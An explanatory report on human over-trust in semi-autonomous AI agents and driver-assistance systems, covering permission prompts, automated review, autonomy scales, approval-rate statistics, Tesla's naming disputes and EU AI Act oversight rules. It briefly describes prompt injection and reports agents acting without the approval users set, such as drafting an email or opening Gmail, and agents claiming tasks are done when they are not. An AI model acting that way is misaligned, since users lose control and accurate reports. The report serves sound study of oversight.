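# Over-trust in semi-autonomous AI agents and the quality of human oversight

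## What semi-autonomous agents are and what it means to trust one too much

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code. A semi-autonomous agent takes many of these actions on its own while a person supervises it, approves its actions or takes over. Browser agents operate websites, computer-use agents operate a whole computer, and coding agents edit files and run commands. Driver-assistance systems put drivers in a similar position, because the car steers and the driver has to catch its mistakes. Over-trust means trusting such a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. The danger is that the person supervising the system fails to stop its errors.

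### Booking a trip, step by step

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to find and book a return flight to Oslo for a long weekend in March, for under 400 euros. The details vary by product, so this example combines features of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in the Chrome browser, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

The first error may be the user's, since the instruction doesn't mention the suitcase. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to state the outcome they want, the website and any constraints, and rereading the request at this point takes little effort.

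Gemini then drafts a plan and waits until the user clicks "Start Task". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check first that Gemini has understood the prompt, the page and their personal information correctly. The plan would show a wrong month or city, but not a baggage fee, because the agent has not yet looked at any fares.

The agent then opens a travel site. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it visits a new website. At a login page, the user types the password into a separate form that the model cannot see. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing, and the user can also check the address and notice that the site is not the airline's.

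Then the agent reads the page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into perception, decision and execution, and stresses that the agent perceives only part of what matters. Even with a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, information can be hidden, delayed or out of date. On a travel site, a baggage fee might be inside a folded panel, or a fare might have expired a minute ago. The user would have to open the same page to notice. Some problems escape even a person who is looking at the screen. In a prompt injection, someone plants malicious instructions in a page or an email, and Google warns that this text may be invisible to the user while the agent reads it.

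A slightly wrong screen coordinate causes a misclick, and Chen and colleagues point out that even a small checkbox can have large consequences. A misclick could add travel insurance, for example. Someone watching live could catch the mistake, but ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes the laptop, so there may well be nobody watching.

Before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, ChatGPT should stop and ask for confirmation in the chat. This is the user's last easy chance to catch anything missed so far, and how much it helps depends on what the request includes. If the request gives the right dates and a price of 380 euros but omits the baggage, a user who reads every word will still approve the wrong ticket, because the problem is visible only on the checkout page.

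The three products handle payment differently. ChatGPT can pay once the user confirms. Gemini may ask the user to take over the tab and finish the transaction, so a person at least sees the checkout page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases, whatever permissions the user has granted.

Finally, the agent reports that it has finished. The mistakes Google lists for Gemini include putting the wrong quantity in a cart and confirming that a task is done when it is not. So the agent's report is weak evidence that the trip was booked. The airline's email and the card statement are better evidence, but by the time they arrive, correcting a mistake may mean paying a change fee.

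### Ways of supervising an agent

The booking combines several kinds of supervision that other products use separately. The most demanding is approval of each action. The agent stops at every step, or at every risky step, and shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny that one action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This gives the user many chances to notice an error but interrupts them often.

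A user can instead watch the agent work and take over when something looks wrong. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk in Gemini's browsing, and says the company's safeguards are not meant to replace it. According to the same help page, subscribers on the most expensive plan can run up to 200 browsing tasks a day, which is probably more than anyone would watch.

With plan approval, the user makes the decision before the agent starts work. In the older version of the Claude side panel, the user approves a list of websites and an approach, and Claude then acts on its own within those limits, except for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. This works when the plan includes the detail that could go wrong, but the plan for the Oslo trip covers only the dates and not the fare conditions.

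With automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. The user sees only the cases that the reviewer refers to them. Automated review can be added without expanding the agent's access. In OpenAI's version, the agent still works inside the same sandbox, which limits it to certain files and network connections, and the reviewer replaces the user in deciding whether to approve requests to go outside it.

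The last option is to let the agent finish and then check the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that edits files without asking, for programmers who would rather read all the changes afterwards. This works well for code, because a programmer can usually undo an edit, but much less well for buying a non-refundable ticket.

In late 2026 the leading companies disagreed on which of these should be the default. Anthropic had moved furthest towards automated review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team plans from August 14, and an October update extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps. By late November Anthropic listed automated review as the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan. OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer for its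 desktop app and for Codex, its coding agent. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable automated review in the settings before they can select it. OpenAI's cloud browser also asks the user about new sites and consequential steps. Google combined plan approval with confirmations and takeovers. In October GitHub (2026) released model-judged approvals for its Copilot coding tools as an optional mode, alongside a manual mode and one that allows everything.

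These defaults are recent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in late May and early June and found that both Claude and Codex asked the user by default. They also found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. A user with that setting would reasonably believe that they were approving every action.

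### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. This definition makes autonomy a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role at each level.

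| User's role | When the user is involved | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Throughout; the agent helps on request | Plan and direct the whole task |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Often; both plan and do parts of the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| Consultant (level 3) | When the agent seeks preferences or feedback | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without direct takeover |
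| Approver (level 4) | Only at obstacles, logins and consequential actions | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| Observer (level 5) | Not at all | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The difference between a consultant and an approver matters for oversight. On the Oslo trip, the agent would ask a consultant, "Do you care more about price or arrival time?" It would show an approver one flight it had already chosen and a button to approve it. Approving takes less effort than answering the consultant's question, and an inattentive person can do it just as fast as an attentive one. Feng and colleagues raise meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for the approver role.

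One product can span several roles. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry placed the tool, which OpenAI has since retired, anywhere from collaborator to approver. The user could take over, and the agent could ask for feedback and sometimes continue if it received none.

The usual scale for car automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The most important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 3, where responsibility for noticing trouble shifts from the driver to the system. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system signals them to.

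The numbers on the two scales do not correspond, so it is safer to use "Level" only for cars and the role names for agents. Still, the SAE distinction between Levels 2 and 3 shows a mismatch in how browser agents are supervised. An approver who waits for prompts behaves like a Level 3 driver. But Google tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases, and should monitor important tasks closely. This is much closer to a Level 2 driver's duty.

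### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

A person trusts a system if they expect it to do what they need when the outcome is uncertain. They rely on it if they let its action or answer stand without doing or checking the work themselves. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and the two often, but not always, go together. An office worker with a deadline may doubt the agent and click "approve" anyway. Someone else may trust the agent but still book their own flights because they enjoy doing it.

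Reliance is the easier one to observe. If we know whether the system was right, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance: the correct ticket goes through | Under-reliance: the user discards a good booking and starts again |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the user approves the ticket without the suitcase | Appropriate rejection: the user spots the missing suitcase and refuses |

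The table classifies outcomes and gives little information about attitudes. A traveller who approves without looking and happens to get the right ticket falls in the "appropriate" cell, even if they trusted the agent far too much. One who checks the checkout page carefully but misses a concealed fee counts as over-reliant, even though they didn't trust the agent blindly. To establish over-trust, a researcher needs to observe more than one decision and measure the system's actual reliability.

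Two older terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence, as when a user believes an agent has found the "cheapest available fare" without running a search. Complacency is watching a usually reliable system less closely than the task requires. A user who follows every click of the agent's first booking but watches a film during the tenth may have become complacent. Approval fatigue is a narrower term for users paying less attention to permission prompts as they receive more of them.

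Human autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgments and act on them. It differs from an agent's autonomy, and more of one does not automatically mean less of the other. A person's judgment probably will not change if an agent retrieves their receipts, but it might if the agent decides for months which job adverts they see.

### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

Users approve nearly everything that coding agents propose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% of permission prompts in March, and by August the company reported 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) found a rate of 97.1% over one week in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. These rates alone don't prove that people have stopped checking.

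Because most requests are probably harmless, a user's overall approval rate does not show whether they catch the harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. One user refuses 30 requests, including all 10 harmful ones. Another also refuses 30 but approves all 10 harmful ones. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

Automated reviewers also approve almost everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model approved 713 of 720 requests, or about 99%. The model may have judged some of those requests wrongly, but it did not approve them out of boredom. The 97% approval rate among humans is therefore not clear evidence of carelessness.

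Anthropic has a better argument that users approve requests carelessly. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but 3% of individual permission requests, so the same population does push back when something engages it. I'd still be wary of relying on this comparison.

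## What semi-autonomous agents are and what it means to trust one too much

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code, while an ordinary chatbot only answers. A semi-autonomous agent works through many such steps on its own while a human supervises, approves or takes over. Browser agents operate websites for a user, computer-use agents operate a whole computer, and coding agents edit files and run commands. Driver-assistance systems put motorists in a similar position, because the car steers and the driver has to catch its mistakes. Over-trust means trusting such a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants, and the practical danger is that the person supervising it misses errors they were supposed to stop.

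### Booking a trip, step by step

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to find and book a return flight to Oslo for a long weekend in March, for under 400 euros. The details vary by product, so this example draws on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in Chrome, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

The first error may be the user's, because the instruction leaves out the suitcase. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to state the outcome they want, the website and any constraints. Rereading the request at this point takes little effort.

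Gemini next drafts a plan and waits until the user clicks "Start Task". Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check first that Gemini has understood the prompt, the page and their personal information correctly. A wrong month or city would show up in the plan, but a baggage fee would not, because the agent has not yet looked at any fares.

The agent then opens a travel site. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it visits a new website. At a login page, the user types the password into a separate form that is hidden from the model. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing, and the user can also see from the address that the site is not the airline's.

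Then the agent reads the page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a computer-use agent's work into perception, decision and execution, and stresses that the agent perceives only part of what matters. Even with a screenshot and the page's underlying structure, relevant information may be hidden, late or out of date. On a travel site, that might be a baggage fee inside a folded panel or a fare that expired a minute ago. The user would have to open the same page to notice. Even a user looking at the screen can miss some problems. In a prompt injection, someone plants malicious instructions in a page or an email, and Google warns that the agent may read this text while it is invisible to the user.

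An agent can also misclick if it gets a screen coordinate slightly wrong, and Chen and colleagues point out that a small checkbox can have large consequences. A misclick could add travel insurance, for example. Someone watching live could catch the error, but ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps going after the user closes the laptop, so there may well be nobody watching.

Before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, ChatGPT should stop and ask for confirmation in the chat. This is the user's last chance to catch earlier mistakes easily, but whether they can depends on what the request includes. If it gives the right dates and a price of 380 euros but omits the baggage, a user who reads every word will still approve the wrong ticket, because the problem is visible only on the checkout page.

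The three products handle payment differently. ChatGPT can pay on some sites once the user confirms. Gemini may ask the user to take over the tab and finish the transaction, so a person at least sees the checkout page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases, whatever permissions the user has granted.

Finally, the agent reports that it has finished. Google's list of mistakes Gemini can make includes putting the wrong quantity in a cart and confirming that a task is done when it is not. The agent's report is therefore weak evidence that the trip is booked. The airline's email and the card statement are better evidence, though by then fixing a mistake may mean paying a change fee.

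### Ways of supervising an agent

The booking combines several supervision arrangements that other products use separately. The most demanding is approval of each action. The agent stops at every step, or only at risky types of step, and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that one action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This gives the user many chances to notice an error but also interrupts them often.

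A user can instead watch the agent work and take over when something looks wrong. Google calls this monitoring the most important protection against risk in Gemini's browsing, and does not intend its own safeguards to replace it. But Google also allows Ultra subscribers up to 200 browsing tasks a day, which is probably more than anyone would watch.

With plan approval, the user makes the decision at the start. In the older version of the Claude side panel, the user approves a list of websites and an approach, and Claude then acts on its own within those limits, except for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. This works when the plan includes the detail that could go wrong, but the plan for the Oslo trip covers the dates and not the fare conditions.

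With automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. The user sees only the cases that the reviewer refers to them. Automated review does not necessarily expand what the agent can access. In OpenAI's version, the agent works inside a sandbox that limits it to certain files and network connections. The reviewer replaces the user in deciding on requests to go outside the sandbox, but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

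A user can also let the agent finish and then check the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that edits files without asking, for programmers who would rather read all the changes afterwards. This suits code, where a programmer can usually undo an edit, but it is much less suitable for buying a non-refundable ticket.

In late 2026 the leading companies disagreed on which of these should be the default. Anthropic had moved furthest towards automated review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team plans from August 14, and an October update extended it to new sessions in most Claude apps. By late November Anthropic listed automated review as the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code, on every plan.

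OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer for its desktop app and for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable automated review in the settings before they can select it. Google combined plan approval with confirmations and takeovers. In October, GitHub (2026) released a mode for its Copilot coding tools in which a model decides what to approve. Users can choose this mode, a manual mode or one that allows everything.

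These defaults are recent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in late May and early June and found that both Claude and Codex asked the user by default. They also found that a setting's label can mislead. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. A user who chose that setting would reasonably believe that they were approving every action.

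### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. By this definition, autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak one can do a simple job without consulting the user at all. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user.

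| User's role | When the user is involved | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Throughout; the agent helps on request | Plan and direct the whole task |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Often; both plan and do parts of the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| Consultant (level 3) | When the agent seeks preferences or feedback | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without direct takeover |
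| Approver (level 4) | Only at obstacles, logins and consequential actions | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| Observer (level 5) | Not at all | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The difference between a consultant and an approver matters for oversight. On the Oslo trip, the agent would ask a consultant, "Do you care more about price or arrival time?" It would show an approver a single flight it had already picked and a button to approve it. Pressing the button takes less effort than answering the question, and an inattentive person can do it just as fast as an attentive one. Feng and colleagues raise meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for the approver role.

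One product can span several roles. The AI Agent Index placed *ChatGPT Agent*, which OpenAI has since retired, between collaborator and approver because the user could take over, the agent could ask for feedback, and in some cases it could continue if it received none.

The usual scale for car automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 the system, rather than the driver, must detect problems. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system signals them to.

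The numbers on the two scales do not correspond, so it is safer to keep "Level" for cars and use the role names for agents. But the SAE line between Levels 2 and 3 does reveal a mismatch in browser agents. An approver who waits for prompts behaves like a Level 3 driver. Google, however, tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases, and should monitor important tasks closely, which is much more like a Level 2 driver's duty.

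### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what a person needs when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the person lets the system's action or answer stand without doing or checking the work themselves. The two often go together, but an office worker with a deadline may doubt an agent and click "approve" anyway, and someone who trusts the agent may still book their own flights because they enjoy doing it.

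Reliance is the easier one to observe. Once an observer knows whether the system was right, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance: the correct ticket goes through | Under-reliance: the user discards a good booking and starts again |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the user approves the ticket without the suitcase | Appropriate rejection: the user spots the missing suitcase and refuses |

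The table classifies outcomes, so it shows little about how much a person trusted the agent. A traveller who approves a booking without looking and happens to get the right ticket is classed as "appropriate", even if they trusted the agent far too much. One who checked the checkout page carefully but missed a concealed fee is classed as over-reliant without having trusted the agent blindly. To establish over-trust, a researcher needs data on more than one decision and some measure of how reliable the system was.

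Two older terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence, as when a user accepts an agent's claim that a fare is the cheapest available without running a search. Complacency is watching a usually reliable system less closely than the task requires. A user who follows every click of the agent's first booking but watches a film during the tenth may have become complacent. Approval fatigue is a narrower term for paying less attention to permission prompts as they accumulate.

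Human autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgments and act on them. It differs from an agent's autonomy, and increasing one does not necessarily reduce the other. A person's judgment is probably unaffected when an agent retrieves their receipts, but it might change if an agent decides for months which job adverts they see.

### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

Users approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% of permission prompts in March, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reported 97.1% over one week for the coding tool Kiro. These rates alone don't prove that people have stopped checking.

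Because most requests are probably harmless, a user's overall approval rate doesn't show whether they catch the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. One user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones. Another refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. The rate also leaves out anything the agent did without asking. Kiro asked before only 15.8% of its tool calls, so its users refused fewer than one in 200 of all calls.

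*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model also approved nearly every request, 713 of 720, or about 99%. The model may not have judged all 713 correctly, but boredom can't explain its approval rate. The 97% approval rate among humans is therefore not clear evidence of carelessness.

Anthropic has a better argument for carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do push back when something engages them. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a user who rejects a plan may simply want a different approach, without having caught an error. A request to run the test suite leaves much less to disagree about, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. To tell careful approval from reflex,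 someone has to know which requests deserved a refusal. Usage logs rarely record that, but an experimenter can know it by planting a bad request.

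## How makers and laws describe these systems

Before approving an agent's first request, a user has seen the product's name and probably some advertising, and either can shape how much checking they think the system needs. Makers tend to stress how little the user has to do, but their instructions leave the user responsible for what goes wrong. Regulators have challenged this mismatch mainly in cars, objecting to Tesla's product names for a decade.

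### Launch claims and the supervision behind them

Anthropic introduced automated review in Claude Code to address constant interruptions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the old default, programmers could not start a large task and walk away because Claude would keep asking for approval. The announcement warns that the reviewing model may still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends running the mode in isolated environments. Anthropic calls the mode "safer", meaning safer than skipping permission checks altogether. The announcement does not compare it with a person who reads each request.

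Google's help page for Gemini, which tells users to monitor the browsing themselves, has a title that offers to "complete tasks for you".

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. The company was defending agents that ignore robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors are asked to avoid. The comparison fails as a description of supervision. An employer can phone a human assistant halfway through an errand, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that Comet's users could not easily intervene or steer it until it had finished.

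According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), from May 2021 Tesla advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV adds that the cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot. By contrast, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, noted in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature".

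A maker can design a system to remind drivers to supervise it, and an alarm is harder to miss than an instruction in the manual. When IIHS compared five Level 2 systems in 2019, Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera to follow the driver's gaze and warned drivers who were not looking forward. The other four, including Autopilot, warned only when they detected no hands on the wheel.

### Controls in 30 agents

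Staufer and colleagues compared 30 widely used agents on the market at the end of 2025. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each, from who develops it to whether a user can stop it. The table gives their counts for supervision and safety testing.

| What the developers' public information describes | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the agent's reasoning visible | 10 |
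| A summary of the reasoning, without detailed records of tool use | 6 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| No easy way for the user to intervene during a task | 5 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |

Two thirds of the agents have a documented stop control, but far fewer offer a live view, and a stop control only helps if someone notices a problem in time. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

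The browser agents were among the most autonomous products in the index, and their users acted as approvers or observers. Four of the five asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Business agents often change category between set-up and use. For example, HubSpot's Breeze requires approval of actions by default when a customer configures an agent, but an agent triggered by a database change can run without any approval. A buyer who reads "approval required by default" could easily miss this exception.

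For the index, Staufer and colleagues read documents and looked at interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved. A blank entry means they found no public information, so an agent may still have an undocumented stop button. They asked every company for corrections, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Walkthroughs can reveal problems that documents don't. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. When Michael and Roesner used ChatGPT's agent mode in 2026, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode required permission for this. Reading email is not a purchase, so these findings are compatible, but a user who knew about the checkout rule might well have expected the agent to ask before opening their inbox.

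Michael and Roesner found a similar problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them.

### Whether a name changes what people believe

The best evidence on names comes from a survey experiment that IIHS ran by telephone in 2018, reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers spoke to a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each about two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, so about 800 people answered questions about each name. The drivers heard only the names, with no brand or description of what the systems did, and judged whether various behaviours would be safe while the system was on.

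According to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. No other name in the survey exceeded 33%. Drivers were also more likely to think the survey's other behaviours, including reading a book and texting, were safe with Autopilot than with any other system. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

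Because Teoh assigned the names at random, differences between the drivers are unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. The interviewers did not mention Tesla, but many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot and its reputation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word itself from that of years of publicity.

Going by the names alone, drivers ranked Super Cruise and Autopilot the wrong way round. Fewer drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for doing so.

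The survey measured what people believed, not how they drove. Few respondents had used a Level 2 system, and owners also learn from the car's warnings and from experience. Teoh acknowledges that a name alone cannot teach anyone to use a system properly, and treats the name as one piece of information among several. Applying these percentages to AI agents would also be risky. An equivalent test would give people the same browser agent under different names and count how many of its errors they caught.

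Even with a better name, drivers would still have to understand what the system is doing from moment to moment. In a second study reported by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class and explained what its driver-assistance display meant. Half first received a short introduction to the icons. Most people in both groups struggled when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. The introduction helped people notice when lane centring was inactive, though they often could not explain why it was inactive.

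### Tesla's names before regulators and courts

In 2016, Germany's motor transport authority asked Tesla to stop using the name Autopilot. Tesla replied that in aerospace an autopilot has long meant a support system that works under a pilot's direct supervision (Electrek, 2016). This is a fair point about pilots, but the IIHS survey suggests that many drivers understand the word differently.

California's case took longer. In November 2023, the DMV filed formal accusations against both of Tesla's licences in the state, one to manufacture cars and one to sell them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla first argued that the DMV had implicitly approved both names by knowing about them for years without acting, and that the accusations violated the company's right to free speech.

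An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. That December the California DMV agreed that Tesla had broken state law, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the Autopilot name. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had discontinued the Autopilot feature itself throughout the US and Canada.

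Tesla had sued the DMV four days before that announcement to overturn the finding. According to EVMagz, the company argues that the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could drive without supervision. Tesla has complied and kept its licences, but it still disputes that it did anything wrong.

Tesla's objection matters beyond this case. The DMV could judge the wording misleading by comparing the advertisements with what the cars could do, without finding a driver who had looked away from the road because of a name. Even after a crash, a record that the driver's hands were off the wheel does not show what the driver believed about the system or where that belief came from.

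Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a judge allowed thousands of Californian buyers to sue together because they had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on October 16, 2026, holding that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

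European regulators negotiated a new name for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In April 2026 the Dutch authorities approved a restricted version of the system and stated that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". Germany's transport ministry then called the name misleading, because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver stays fully responsible. In October Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes that the company kept the original name for its closely related US system.

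Tesla barely changed the rest of its sales pitch when it dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, compared the new German page with the American one and found that it was a translation with the product name replaced. Tesla still promises there that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under active supervision with minimal intervention, and the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

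A rule about names also does not cover social media posts. Digital Trends reported that the US road safety regulator wrote to Tesla in 2024 because the company's X account had reposted or endorsed posts showing disengaged drivers. The regulator thought such posts could encourage people to see a supervised system as a robotaxi.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses marketing more directly, by creating two offences. Ministers can reserve words or symbols for vehicles authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses a reserved term to promote any other vehicle commits an offence. The second offence covers communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Neither offence requires proof that anyone was actually confused, though the second requires that confusion was likely. A court could therefore convict without deciding whether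 an advertisement had changed anyone's driving, which would avoid much of the argument in California.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Rules on marketing limit what makers may tell users. The EU AI Act also requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can supervise them. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under these rules, while one that books a holiday probably would not. Cars have their own approval rules.

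The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border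 control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt it will do much to reduce that bias. The provider must make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, where motivation and working conditions also contribute to it. If an employer gave a recruiter 30 seconds to check each ranking from a hiring tool, the recruiter would accept most rankings unread, even if the tool's developer had displayed every warning the law might demand.

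A separate article does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence. But even a competent overseer who knows about automation bias may give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate that risk and not just require awareness of it. They also expect enforcement to be hard, because to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority would often need to know what an unbiased decision would have been. People may not agree on what that decision was in the case of a rejected job applicant, for example.

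The high-risk rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the new deadlines are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is August 2, 2030.

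The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply. The lateness of these standards matters for automation bias in particular, because Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people interact with AI. The amendment also weakened a general duty on staff training. Companies that provide or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

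### Whether oversight duties protect people or excuse bad systems

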